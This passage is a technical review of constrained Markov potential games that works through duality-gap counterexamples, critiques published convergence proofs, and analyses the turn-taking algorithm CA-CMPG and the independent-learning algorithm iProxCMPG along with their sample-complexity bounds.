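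Putting a price on cost is attractive because good algorithms already exist for unconstrained potential games. Alatur and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Leonardos and colleagues showing that agents can reach an ε-Nash policy by independently improving their own policies, in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². One could let the agents learn at a fixed price, raise the price if the cost is above the limit, lower it if the cost is below, and repeat. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) took this approach for cooperative agents with common limits. According to Alatur and colleagues, the method worked well in experiments but had no theoretical guarantee.

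For a single agent, strong duality provides that guarantee. Here the dual problem is to choose the price that minimizes the highest achievable L. Its value is never below the constrained optimum, and the method would be justified if the two were always equal.

### A two-agent counterexample

Alatur and colleagues disprove this with a one-step cooperative game. Two agents each choose A or B, and the limit on expected cost is 1/2.

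| Actions | Shared reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Let x and y be the probabilities with which the agents choose B. The expected reward is 3 − x − y + 3xy and the expected cost is xy. For any given cost, the reward is highest when x + y is smallest, which means x = y. Writing t for the common probability, the reward is 3 − 2t + 3t². It starts at 3, dips to about 2.67 at t = 1/3 and then rises until the limit stops it at t = √½, or about 0.707. The reward there is 4.5 − √2, about 3.09, which is the constrained optimum. (The paper gives this figure but later prints 3, a slip. The agents earn 3 if both always choose A.)

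In the dual problem, L is linear in each of x and y, so a pair of deterministic choices always maximises it. L is 3 + λ/2 if both choose A and 4 − λ/2 if both choose B. Mismatched choices give 2 + λ/2, which is always less than 3 + λ/2. The larger of the first two values is lowest at λ = 1, where both equal 3.5. The dual value is therefore 3.5, which is above the primal value of 3.09, so strong duality fails.

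At a price of 1, the agents maximise L if both choose A or both choose B. Both choosing A is safe and is a constrained equilibrium, but it falls short of the optimum. Both choosing B has a cost of 1, twice the limit. The true optimum does not maximise L at any price. Its cost is exactly at the limit, so its L is 3.09 whatever the price, while the maximum of L is always at least 3.5.

At a price of 3 − √2, or about 1.59, neither agent can gain by leaving the true optimum. If one agent chooses B with probability 0.707, the other is then indifferent between A and B. But this equilibrium is unstable. If one agent chooses B slightly more often, the other strictly prefers B, and if it chooses B slightly less often, the other strictly prefers A. Learners that follow their own incentives would soon drift away from the optimum.

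### The gap is the value of a shared signal

If the agents could watch the same coin toss, they could both choose A on heads and B on tails. Their expected reward would be 3.5 at an expected cost of 1/2, which matches the dual value. No shared signal can do better, because the reward minus the cost is at most 3 for every pair of actions, so an expected cost of at most 1/2 limits the expected reward to 3.5. The agents lose the duality gap of √2 − 1, about 0.41, because they have to randomise separately.

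The same is true of any cooperative Markov game in which some joint policy keeps cost strictly below the limit. At a fixed price, a planner who controls all the agents faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy. The agents can carry out that policy without a shared signal, so adding a signal doesn't change the dual value. With a signal, the problem is one large CMDP, for which strong duality holds. Alatur and colleagues use the same comparison with a CMDP to explain the failure. The dual value is therefore the best reward the agents can achieve within the limit when they share a signal, and the duality gap is the extra reward the signal makes possible.

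### An unsafe optimum without a gap

The safety problem can remain even when there is no duality gap. In the junction game, the best feasible value of p + q is 1.1, with one driver always going and the other going 10% of the time. The Lagrangian is p + q + λ(0.1 − pq). Its maximum is the larger of 1 + 0.1λ, when one driver goes and the other waits, and 2 − 0.9λ, when both go. This maximum is lowest at λ = 1, where both expressions equal the best feasible value of 1.1, so there is no gap.

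A shared signal therefore cannot raise the drivers' highest total, but it can divide that total evenly. A traffic light that sends both drivers 10% of the time and otherwise alternates between them would give each 0.55, while independent drivers who split the risk equally get 0.316 each.

At the price of 1, a driver who goes earns 1 if the other waits and 1 − 1 = 0 if they collide. These payoffs are the same as in the single-lane bridge, so every joint policy in which at least one driver always goes maximises the potential, including the one in which both always go. Under that policy a collision is certain and the cost is ten times the limit, but neither driver has a reason to change because each would also earn 0 by waiting.

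Alatur and colleagues make the same point by changing the reward for mismatched choices in their counterexample from 2 to 3. This closes the gap, since the constrained optimum and the dual value are both 3.5. But at a price of 1, the reward minus the cost is 3 for every pair of actions, so every joint policy maximizes it. That includes the policy where both agents always choose B, which exceeds the cost limit. It also includes the policy where each agent chooses B half the time, which is safe but not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise the reward from 3.25 to 3.5 by always choosing B.

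This failure also appeared in the grid world, where under one solution of the dual problem the two agents collided once in every run, ten times the limit.

Raising the price slightly above 1 breaks the tie but creates other problems. At the junction, the best joint policy then has one driver always going and the other never going. This is safe, but it leaves permitted risk unused and is not a constrained equilibrium, because the waiting driver could go 10% of the time. In the original counterexample, the potential is now highest when both agents choose A, which is safe, but both choosing B remains an equilibrium of the priced game until the price reaches 2. Below that price, an agent whose partner chooses B gets 4 − λ for choosing B and only 2 for choosing A. Learners that start with both choosing B therefore gain nothing by switching alone, and the cost stays at twice the limit.

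### A convergence claim for the price method

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) return to the price method in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* and report that it converges. They acknowledge that the method can fail without strong duality, but claim that the ordinary Slater condition for games, with a fixed margin u, restores duality.

In each iteration of the algorithm, a solver finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game at the current price. The price then rises if the equilibrium policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls if the cost is below it. After T iterations, the algorithm outputs one of the policies it has produced, drawn at random. One version draws uniformly, and the other favors later iterations by weighting iteration t in proportion to log(t+1). The "weighted" output policy is therefore a mixture of whole joint policies, not a single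 joint policy with averaged action probabilities.

The counterexample satisfies their Slater condition with u = 1/2, because either agent can bring the cost to 0 by always choosing A, but its duality gap is 0.41. Their duality theorem is therefore false when agents randomise independently, as their definition of equilibrium requires.

The proof writes the Lagrangian as a linear function of the probability distribution over complete runs of the game. Its error is to assume that the possible distributions form a convex set. "Both choose A" and "both choose B" each belong to that set, but an equal mixture of them is the shared coin toss, which independent agents cannot produce. Feng and colleagues adapted the argument from *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (Chen, Ma and Zhou, 2022), where the set is convex because only one agent's behaviour varies while the rest of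 the joint policy stays fixed.

The convergence proof uses duality for only one agent at a time, which is legitimate, but it has a separate problem. Feng and colleagues claim that the expected amount by which the randomly drawn policy exceeds the limit shrinks towards zero, at a rate of about 1/√T if the solver is exact. Policies below the limit count as zero in this average and cannot offset those above it, so for the claim to hold, nearly all the policies would have to be nearly safe.

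Suppose the solver in the counterexample always returns an equilibrium with the highest potential. While the price is below 1, both agents choose B, and the price rises. Once it passes 1, both choose A, and the price falls by the same amount per iteration. From then on, about half the policies have a cost of 1, which is 0.5 over the limit, so the average excess is about 0.25. This is well above the bound of about 0.016 that Feng and colleagues state for a million equally weighted iterations. Giving more weight to later iterations doesn't help, because the switching never stops.

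The mistake is in their Lemma 8, which compares the algorithm's prices with a reference price that depends on whether the current policy breaks the limit. Lemma 8 relies on an earlier lemma that holds only when the reference price is fixed.

A different solver could avoid this problem in this game. If the agents start each iteration from their previous policies, they keep choosing B until the price reaches 2 and then switch to A. The price then falls back to 0, but they stay with A because it is still an equilibrium at that price.

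The junction game offers no such escape. At any price below 1, going is better than waiting whatever the other driver does, so the only equilibrium is for both to go. At any price above 1, it is an equilibrium for one to go and the other to wait. The price rises nine times as fast in the first case as it falls in the second, so the drivers collide with certainty in one iteration out of ten. The average excess is 0.09, against a stated bound of about 0.02 after a million iterations. (Above a price of 1 there is also an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. A solver that always chose it would end at the even split, but it is unstable in the same way as the optimum of the counterexample.)

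A weaker guarantee does hold for the equally weighted average over all iterations. In each iteration, the price changes by a step size η times the excess over the limit, unless that would make it negative. The net excess over all iterations is therefore at most the final price divided by η. The Slater condition keeps the price bounded, because at a high enough price any agent would rather switch to its safe policy than incur the penalty for a violation. With η = 1/√T, the average cost over T iterations exceeds the limit by at most a constant divided by √T. In the junction game, the average settles at the limit of 0.1 collisions, but every individual policy has a collision probability of either 0 or 1.

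Averaging also hides how far the policies are from equilibrium. Feng and colleagues measure this by how much an agent could gain by switching to its best policy within the limit. A driver who waits while the other goes could gain 0.1. When both go, the gain is −0.9, a loss, because staying within the limit means going only 10% of the time. If the same driver waits whenever only one goes, its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the mixture looks like an equilibrium by this measure even though none of its policies is one.

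The agents must also use the same random draw. Suppose the two drivers take turns waiting during training, and each later draws an iteration independently. Each then goes with probability 0.55, and the chance of a collision is about 0.30, three times the limit. A shared draw brings the average back to 0.1, but it requires a shared signal, which independent learners do not have.

Feng and colleagues' test of the Slater condition does not depend on the faulty steps. For each agent, it treats all the other agents as one opponent that maximizes the cost, and solves that zero-sum game. If the agent can still keep the cost below the limit, it has a single fallback policy that is safe whatever the others do. With three or more agents, the merged opponent can coordinate in ways that independent agents cannot, so a game may fail the test and still satisfy the condition.

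An operator could also measure the cost of each policy before using it and discard the unsafe ones. At the junction, if the solver has returned only deterministic policies, the remaining policies are those in which one driver always goes and the other always waits.

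## Learning an equilibrium by taking turns

Because Lagrange multipliers can lead a group of agents to an unsafe policy, Alatur and colleagues search for an equilibrium directly. Their algorithm, CA-CMPG (coordinate ascent for constrained Markov potential games), lets only one agent at a time change its policy. That agent faces an ordinary CMDP, for which strong duality holds and reliable methods exist. CA-CMPG extends Nash-CA, which *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) introduced for potential games without constraints.

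### One round of the algorithm

The game lasts a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The agents choose a tolerance ε and start from a feasible joint policy. Each round then goes as follows.

1. All agents but one freeze their policies. The remaining agent looks for the policy that earns it the most while keeping the joint policy within every limit. Its answer must be feasible and within ε/2 of the best possible reward.
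2. The agent notes how much it would gain and returns to its old policy. The next agent then does the same, against the same frozen policies.
3. Once every agent has had a turn, they compare gains. If the largest gain exceeds ε/2, the agent that found it adopts its new policy and the others keep their old ones. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

When both drivers at the junction start at 0.2 and best-respond simultaneously, the chance of a collision rises to 0.25. Under CA-CMPG, only one driver, say the first, moves to 0.5 and gains 0.3. The chance of a collision is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, exactly the limit. Neither driver can gain in the next round, so the algorithm stops at an equilibrium.

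The second driver stays at 0.2, although it could have gained as much as the first. Adopting the largest gain can also favour a driver who is already ahead. From (0.25, 0.2), the first driver could gain 0.25 and the second only 0.2, so the first moves and uses all the slack in the constraint. Starting with both drivers waiting is the most obviously safe choice, but it leads to the most unequal result, because one driver moves to 1 and the other can then go only 10% of the time.

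The algorithm may also stop at an equilibrium that isn't the best one. In the two-agent game that Alatur and colleagues used to show that strong duality can fail, both agents choosing A is a safe starting point and already an equilibrium. If the algorithm starts there, it stops immediately with a reward of 3, while the optimum is about 3.09.

### Why it stops

Each adopted change raises one agent's reward, and therefore the potential, by more than ε/2. Any joint policy can be turned into any other by replacing the agents' policies one at a time. Each replacement changes that agent's reward, and therefore the potential, by at most H. With n agents, the potential can rise by at most nH in total, so the agents adopt fewer than 2nH/ε changes.

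For two agents, a horizon of 6 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 240 rounds. A policy changes in at most 239 of them, and one more round is needed to confirm that neither agent can gain enough to change its policy. Each agent solves one CMDP per round, so the two agents solve up to 480 CMDPs in total.

When the algorithm stops, no agent has found a gain above ε/2, and each agent's search may have missed up to another ε/2. No agent can therefore gain more than ε, so the joint policy is an ε-Nash policy. The proof also holds if the algorithm doesn't choose the largest gain, because any gain above ε/2 raises the potential enough. Without a potential, the process may never end. In matching pennies, for example, the losing player would turn their coin over in every round.

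### Why every policy along the way must be feasible

Suppose an agent's solver may overshoot the limit by 0.01. From p = q = 0.2, the first driver could then move to 0.55, which raises the chance of a collision to 0.11. To get back to 0.1, either the first driver must drop to 0.5 or the second must drop to about 0.18. Either change would lower the reward of the driver who makes it, so neither counts as a gain. The algorithm then stops with a policy that breaks the limit. Alatur and colleagues warn of this problem in general terms.

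An infeasible start can be worse, since an agent may have no feasible policy. Suppose two cars incur a cost of 1 if at least one blocks a fire lane, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. If each blocks it with probability 0.2, neither car acting alone can bring the expected cost below 0.2.

With a single limit, the agents can find a feasible start by ignoring their rewards and jointly minimising the cost. This is an ordinary decision process, so it has a deterministic solution that the agents can carry out separately. But it can be very large, since ten agents with four actions each have over a million joint actions in every state. Finding a feasible start can be even harder with several limits. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* cites a 1986 result by Witsenhausen that finding a feasible point is NP-hard even for two players whose constraints are linear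 in each player's own strategy.

Alatur and colleagues offer a shortcut for finding a feasible choice under several cost limits when each agent has its own state and the agents' costs add up. Each agent separately minimises the largest of its contributions to the various costs, which can miss a feasible choice. Suppose there are two costs, each with a limit of 0.7. Agent 1 can contribute 0.6 to the first cost and nothing to the second, or 0.5 to each. Agent 2 can contribute nothing to the first and 0.6 to the second, or 0.5 to each. Under the shortcut, both agents contribute 0.5 to each cost, so each cost totals 1 and exceeds its limit. If both agents took their other option, each cost would total only 0.6. A linear programme over all the agents' occupancy measures would find this feasible choice.

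### Learning the transitions

The exploration version, CA-CMPG-E, is for agents that know the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities. The solver must now return, with high probability, a feasible policy within ε/4 of the best. The agents estimate gains by running each policy for M episodes and averaging the rewards. If every average is accurate to within ε/8, a measured gain above ε/2 means the true gain is above ε/4, so the maximum number of rounds doubles to 4nH/ε.

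For a total failure probability of δ, half of which covers these estimates, Alatur and colleagues set

M = (32H²/ε²) log(32n²H/(εδ)).

In the two-agent example, δ = 0.05 requires about 1.4 million episodes for each policy. Over the maximum of 480 rounds, measuring the gains alone could take about 16 billion time steps. These are worst-case figures, but the guarantee calls for far more training than is practical.

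The cost of solving the CMDPs comes on top. The first bound assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action on request. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples is at most

n |S| H⁸ (|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|) / (ε³ζ²) + n²H⁴/ε³,

where the second term is for measuring gains. The action counts add instead of multiplying, because each agent solves its own problem. Ten agents with four actions each contribute a factor of 40, not a million.

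Here ζ is the game's Slater constant. Given the other agents' policies, each agent can keep the cost below the limit by some maximum margin, and ζ is the smallest such margin across all agents and all choices of the others' policies. In the junction game ζ is 0.1, because a driver can always wait. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would lower ζ to 0.01 and make the first term 100 times as large.

The constant matters because the solver has to aim εζ/(64H) below the real limit, so that a small error in its cost estimate doesn't cause a violation. Lowering the limit sacrifices reward, by as much as 2H/ζ per unit of cost. When ζ is small, the margin must therefore be very small and the estimates very accurate. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples, which is where the 1/ζ² comes from.

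Two of the three factors of 1/ε come from the same rule, and the third comes from the number of rounds. Halving ε therefore takes eight times as many samples. Of the eight factors of H, four come from errors in the transition probabilities building up over an episode, two from the margin, one from sampling each time step separately, and one from the number of rounds.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable for a single agent in a discounted CMDP if the final policy must not violate the limit at all. If a small violation is acceptable, learning a CMDP takes no more samples than learning an ordinary decision process, up to logarithmic factors. CA-CMPG-E can't allow small violations to save samples, because one could trap it. The bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained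 Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) has the same factor for agents that maximize their long-run average reward.

If one bounds the range of the potential by nH and counts single transitions, as the constrained bound does, the main term for Nash-CA is n|S|H⁵(|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|)/ε³. Nash-CA also needs no simulator. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound with the limit is larger by a factor of H³/ζ², which is 21,600 for H = 6 and ζ = 0.1.

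However, the proof of the constrained bound has a gap. The appendix bounds the error in each transition probability but does not sum these errors over the possible next states. Its claim that the estimated values are accurate for all policies at once is false when there are many states. A standard repair adds a factor of |S| to the solver's sample count. Vaswani and colleagues avoid that factor with a more careful argument for discounted CMDPs, so a linear dependence on the number of states may be achievable here.

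The solver itself alternates between updating a penalty weight on cost and updating a policy, and its guarantee covers only the average of the policies it produces. Averaging was a problem when Feng and colleagues mixed whole joint policies. Here the other agents' policies are held fixed, so the solver can average one agent's occupancy measures and convert the result into a single policy. In the estimated model, that policy's reward and cost exactly equal the averages over the policies the solver produced.

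Both solvers that Alatur and colleagues analyse handle only one limit. The published version of their paper defines ζ for several limits as the smallest margin over them, but the policy can differ for each limit. An agent that must go at most 40% of the time and at least 60% of the time would have a positive ζ but no feasible policy. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) instead uses a single policy chosen to make its smallest margin as large as possible, which is the condition a solver needs.

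### Exploring safely without a simulator

Agents without a simulator have to learn by acting, so an unsafe experiment does real harm. For this case, Alatur and colleagues use DOPE, a single-agent algorithm by Bura and colleagues (2022). DOPE starts by repeating a policy known to be safe, and with high probability every later policy it tries also meets the limit.

This requires the extra assumption that, for some fixed c between 0 and ζ, the agent whose turn it is can obtain a policy that keeps the expected cost at least c below the limit, whatever feasible policies the others are using. A positive ζ guarantees only that such a policy exists, but DOPE must be given the policy and its expected cost before it starts. The current joint policy often doesn't meet this requirement, because a turn can end with the expected cost exactly at the limit, as it did at (0.5, 0.2). A driver can always wait,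 so c can be 0.1. The pump operator in the water-tank game would first have to find out how often the drain is open. According to a footnote in the published version, the assumption comes from this solver, and another solver might not need it.

The bound becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

n |S|² H¹⁰ (|A₁| + … + |Aₙ|) / (ε⁵c²) + n²H⁴/ε³.

DOPE's original guarantee limits the total reward lost during learning but does not identify a single good policy, so Alatur and colleagues replay every policy DOPE produced and keep the best. There are about 1/ε² policies, each needs about 1/ε² episodes, and the number of rounds adds another factor of 1/ε. The total grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε takes 32 times as many samples. The published version raises the open question of whether safe exploration requires this many.

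### The experiments

Alatur and colleagues tested CA-CMPG on two small games with known transitions, so they did not test the exploration version or its sample bounds.

In the first, two agents start in one corner of a four-by-four grid and have six steps to reach a target worth 10. Two other cells are worth 1 and 2. The agents share the sum of their rewards and incur a cost of 1 whenever they occupy the same cell, except at the start and the target. The limit on expected cost is 0.1. Over 20 runs, the average cost rose from 0 to about 0.1, while the gains available to either agent fell to zero within the five rounds plotted. In the example shown, one agent always follows the same route and the other mixes two routes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, so the expected cost equals the limit. This resembles the unequal end of the junction game's curve.

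The second game has eight agents and lasts two steps, with a safe and an unsafe state. Each agent picks one of four actions, A to D, and gets a higher reward when others pick the same one. For the same number of agents, D gives the highest reward and A the lowest. If more than four agents pick the same action in the safe state, the game moves to the unsafe state, where rewards are much lower. It returns to the safe state only if two agents pick each action. The game starts in each state with probability 1/2. The agents incur a cost of 1 if they start in the unsafe state and more than four of them pick the same action at the first step, and the limit on this cost is 0.5. Over 50 runs, the gains fell to zero within the 18 rounds plotted, and the average cost rose from 0 to about 0.5.

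As described, this limit can never bind, because the agents start in the unsafe state only half the time and so no joint policy has an expected cost above 0.5. Yet Alatur and colleagues report that the limit made the agents divide equally between C and D there, when they would otherwise all have chosen D. That is hard to reconcile with a limit that rules nothing out. They also note in the published version that this game may not be a Markov potential game, in which case the convergence theorem does not cover it. The clearest evidence that the method keeps agents within a limit therefore comes from the grid, where the two agents share a reward.

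### What the method asks of self-interested agents

CA-CMPG allows agents to have different rewards, but it needs them to cooperate during training. With ten agents, each spends nine turns out of ten frozen, repeating its old policy while another agent learns. In the safe-exploration version, an agent that keeps learning when it should be frozen can also make another agent's experiments unsafe. If one driver tries going with probability 0.5 because the other goes with probability 0.2, and the other's probability rises to 0.3, the chance of a collision rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

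An agent may find a better policy on its turn and then have to discard it because another agent's gain was larger. At (0.2, 0.2), the driver who loses the tie has already found that it could go with probability 0.5, but it must return to 0.2. If it keeps the new policy, both drivers go with probability 0.5 and collide with probability 0.25, which taking turns was meant to prevent.

An agent can also benefit from lying about its gain. If the second driver reports a gain of 0.31 instead of 0.3, it wins the turn and ends up at 0.5, while the honest driver stays at 0.2. Choosing at random among all agents that report gains above ε/2 would preserve the convergence proof and remove the incentive to exaggerate, but an agent with no real gain could still claim one. A false claim also undermines the bound on the number of rounds, because the potential may not rise when that agent moves.

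A coordinator could check the reports by measuring everyone's rewards, but competitors may not want to disclose theirs. Jordan and colleagues list privacy and the cost of a central coordinator among the reasons for learning independently. They argue that competition rules out coordination in two of their applications, a pollution tax and a marketplace for locally generated energy.

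## Learning an equilibrium independently and at the same time

Competing factories are unlikely to wait while a rival learns, or to tell it how much they hope to gain. Jordan and colleagues designed iProxCMPG (independent proximal-policy algorithm for CMPGs) for this situation. All agents change their policies at once and send each other no messages. *Independent Learning in Markov Potential Games* (2023), an ETH Zurich master's thesis that presents an algorithm of the same design, states that no independent method was previously known to converge in constrained potential games. Although the agents are called independent, they still have to agree on some things, and the convergence proof has a gap when they learn from samples.

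Each agent sees only the shared state, its own actions and rewards, and a cost that is the same for everyone. The game ends after each step with a probability of at least 1 − γ, which takes the place of discounting. Jordan and colleagues write the problem as a minimisation, with 1 − r in place of the reward r, but the formulas below maximise reward.

### Why separate steps add up to a joint step

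When agent i alone changes its policy, its own reward and the potential change by the same amount. The two therefore have the same gradient with respect to that policy:

∇ᵢΦ(π) = ∇ᵢRᵢ(π).

So an agent can increase the potential without knowing it. If every agent takes a step of size ν along its own gradient, the joint policy moves by ν∇Φ(π), just as if a central planner had taken one gradient step. A step may leave an agent with probabilities that are negative or don't sum to 1, and the agent then moves to the nearest valid policy. Each agent can also make this correction separately, because the other agents' policies don't affect which of its own policies are valid. All agents share the same cost, so each can compute its own part of ∇C in the same way.

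An agent estimates its gradient by multiplying the total reward or cost of an episode by the gradient of the log-probability of its own actions. In the junction game, the first driver weights each collision by 1/p, because it collides only when it goes. Collisions happen with probability pq, so the weighted collisions average q, which is the derivative of pq with respect to p. The driver can therefore estimate how strongly its own choice affects the risk without observing the other driver's policy.

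If p is close to zero, the weight 1/p is large and the estimate is very noisy. The agents therefore keep the probability of every action above a small floor, ξ divided by the number of actions.

Learners who update at the same time can violate the constraint even when their combined step follows the gradient of the potential. For example, if two drivers both move from 0.3 to 0.33, they follow that gradient but raise the chance of a collision above the limit of 0.1.

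### The proximal update

iProxCMPG controls the joint step with a penalty on distance. From the current joint policy π⁽ᵗ⁾, the ideal next policy maximises

Φ(π) − ‖π − π⁽ᵗ⁾‖²/(2η)

subject to

C(π) + ‖π − π⁽ᵗ⁾‖²/(2η) + β ≤ α.

The same penalty appears in the objective and in the constraint. In the constraint, it requires longer steps to leave more room below the limit α. The slack β > 0 keeps some room even when the steps are very small, so the constraint approaches C(π) ≤ α − β as the steps shrink.

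The penalty also makes the problem tractable. Φ and C are both nonconvex, but their curvature is bounded by a constant L. With η = 1/(2L), the quadratic term outweighs this curvature, so the penalized problem has a single solution and no other local optima. Strong duality also holds for the penalized problem, even though it fails for the game.

In the junction game, if distance is measured in p and q, the penalty is (p − p⁽ᵗ⁾)² + (q − q⁽ᵗ⁾)². Suppose both drivers start at 0.2 and β is zero. Simultaneous best responses took them to 0.5, where they collided a quarter of the time. The proximal updates take them to 0.290, 0.314 and then 0.316, and the collision probability rises from 0.04 to 0.084, 0.099 and 0.100. With β = 0.01 they would approach 0.3 instead, where each driver could still gain about 0.033.

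An unequal start leads to a very different outcome. If the drivers start at 0.3 and 0.2, the first update takes them to about 0.386 and 0.236, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.15. The derivative of the collision risk is q with respect to p and p with respect to q, so the driver who goes less often has more influence on the risk and gives up more to keep it within the limit. The optimality conditions for the update show that the gap grows at every step where the limit binds, until one driver always goes and the other goes 10% of the time. An equal start stays equal only if the gradients are exact. With sampled gradients, noise would determine which driver ends up always going.

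### Switching between reward and cost

No agent can solve the proximal problem alone, because it involves the joint policy. The agents instead approximate the solution with an inner loop of K small simultaneous steps. At each step they play a batch of B episodes with fixed policies and average the observed costs. All of them took part in the same episodes, so they all get the same estimate Ĉ. They then apply a common test:

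- If Ĉ + β − α ≤ δₖ, every agent steps up its own reward gradient.
- Otherwise, every agent steps down its own part of the cost gradient.

Either way, each agent also moves a little way back towards the policy with which it began the inner loop. This pull comes from the distance penalty, which is a sum of one term per agent. The tolerance δₖ shrinks as the loop goes on. The test leaves out the distance penalty because an agent would need to know everyone's policies to compute it in full.

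The switching method goes back to Polyak (1967), and Jordan and colleagues adapt a version by Lan and Zhou (2020). That version returns a weighted average of the policies from the loop. An average could be unsafe here, like the midpoint of (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The agents instead draw one step at random from those in the second half of the loop that passed the test, with weights that favour later steps, and use its policy as π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾. If no step passed, they use a policy from the start of the loop.

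(The printed pseudocode has two slips. It leaves the limit out of the test for the final draw, and it multiplies the batch's average reward by its average log-probability gradient, which makes the expected gradient B times too small. An agent should multiply the two within each episode and then average.)

### From short steps to an equilibrium

The convergence proof has four stages.

1. **The inner loop comes close to the ideal update.** Because the proximal problem is strongly curved, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K. With exact gradients, K of order 1/ε² gives an error of order ε² in the penalised potential.
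2. **Some outer step is short.** Staying put scores Φ(π⁽ᵗ⁾), so the ideal update must raise the potential by at least ‖π⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ − π⁽ᵗ⁾‖²/(2η). The potential is bounded, so the squared steps can't add up to more than a constant, apart from the inner loop's errors. After a number of outer steps T of order 1/ε², at least one step has a length of at most about ε.
3. **A short step means that the policy nearly satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.** These are the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. They require a price λ ≥ 0 at which no small change in the joint policy noticeably improves Φ − λC. They also require the limit to hold, and λ(α − C) to be close to zero, so that a positive price goes with a limit that is nearly used up. The ideal update satisfies such conditions for the penalised problem, and after a short step the penalty hardly matters.
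4. **Each agent inherits these conditions, with the same λ.** If the other agents keep their policies, agent i faces an ordinary decision process with reward rᵢ − λc. Such processes have a property called gradient dominance, which means that if no small change to a policy helps much, no large change does either. The largest possible gain is at most D/(1 − γ) times the first-order gain, where D compares how often a policy visits each state with how often the game starts there.

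The last stage gives the equilibrium in one line. If agent i switches to any policy that keeps the joint policy π′ feasible, then

Rᵢ(π′) ≤ Rᵢ(π′) + λ(α − C(π′)) ≤ Rᵢ(π) + λ(α − C(π)) + εD/(1−γ) ≤ Rᵢ(π) + ε(1 + D/(1−γ)).

The proof can use a Lagrange multiplier λ here because only one agent's policy varies. It does not show that agents who jointly maximise Φ − λC would find a safe policy.

Only some equilibria satisfy the KKT conditions. Every point with pq = 0.1 is an equilibrium of the junction game, but at (0.5, 0.2) the first driver would need a multiplier of 5 and the second a multiplier of 2, so no single λ satisfies the conditions for both. Only the even split and the two ends of the curve satisfy them exactly. The drivers may therefore pass through many good equilibria before reaching an unequal one.

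The proof also needs what Jordan and colleagues call a uniform Slater condition. From any strictly feasible joint policy, the agents must be able to reach one whose cost plus the distance penalty is below the limit by a margin ζ. Another condition of the same name requires one agent to have a policy that is safe whatever the other agents do. This one lets the agents change their policies together, but the distance penalty limits how far they can move. With distances measured in p and q, the junction game satisfies this condition with ζ of about 0.033.

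Suppose instead that two agents each choose A or B, and may choose the same letter at most half the time. If both start close to choosing uniformly at random, small changes to their policies barely affect the constraint cost. They would need a large step to gain any real margin, and the penalty for that step is too high, so the condition fails.

### A gap when the agents learn from samples

With exact gradients, the stated total is T × K, which is of order 1/ε⁴. With samples, the minimum action probability must shrink with ε, which makes the gradients noisier and increases K to order 1/ε³. Each cost estimate also needs a batch of order 1/ε² samples. The stated total is then of order 1/ε⁷ samples, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 128.

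The proof of the second rate has a gap. The inner loop can return a policy whose cost slightly exceeds the tightened limit α − β. Jordan and colleagues set β to the size of this excess, which keeps the expected cost within the real limit. But when they bound the distance between the returned policy and the ideal update, they give β the wrong sign and drop the distance penalty, so their calculation leaves out the excess. The second stage has a related problem because the current policy may exceed the tightened limit, in which case the next update isn't allowed to keep it.

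With exact gradients, the excess is of order ε², so restoring the missing terms changes the constants but not the rate of 1/ε⁴. With samples, the agents estimate the cost only to within order ε, so the excess is also of order ε and the distance to the ideal update is of order √ε. The direct fix is to estimate costs to within ε², which takes batches of order 1/ε⁴ and raises the total to 1/ε⁹. A more careful argument might lower this total, but the published one does not establish 1/ε⁷.

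### What the theorem promises

The theorem guarantees that for some t up to T, the policy π⁽ᵗ⁾ is a constrained ε-Nash policy in expectation. It does not guarantee this for the final policy π⁽ᵀ⁾, which the algorithm returns.

The result also does not identify which t is good. The second stage of the proof bounds the average squared step, so a t drawn uniformly at random would be good enough in expectation. But all the agents would have to draw the same t, or they would combine policies from different points in training.

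The safety claim is also weaker because it holds only in expectation. The proof bounds the expected cost averaged over the random draws in training, so a particular run could still produce a policy above the limit. This matters little with exact gradients, because every step in the final draw has passed the cost test individually, but when costs are estimated from samples, a policy can pass because its batch happened to contain few accidents.

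Agents can also exceed the cost limit while they learn, because they must play the inner loop's policies to collect data and switch to the cost gradient only after the estimated cost is too high. Only iProxCMPG's ideal updates are always feasible, although Feng and colleagues write that its sampling policies are too. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, which shares an author with the iProxCMPG paper, says that the intermediate policies may leave the feasible region.

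### How the rates compare

The table gives the published sample rates, without constants or logarithmic factors. For independent learning without constraints, Jordan and colleagues cite 1/ε⁶ from Leonardos and colleagues, 1/ε⁵ from Ding and colleagues, and 1/ε⁴·⁵ from Mao and colleagues, all from 2022.

| Method | Cost limit | Who updates | Samples | Increase when ε halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
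| Nash-CA | No | One agent at a time | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Mao and colleagues | No | All at once | 1/ε⁴·⁵ | 23 times |
| Ding and colleagues | No | All at once | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| CA-CMPG with a simulator | Yes | One agent at a time | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| CA-CMPG with safe exploration | Yes | One agent at a time | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| iProxCMPG, as stated | Yes | All at once | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times |

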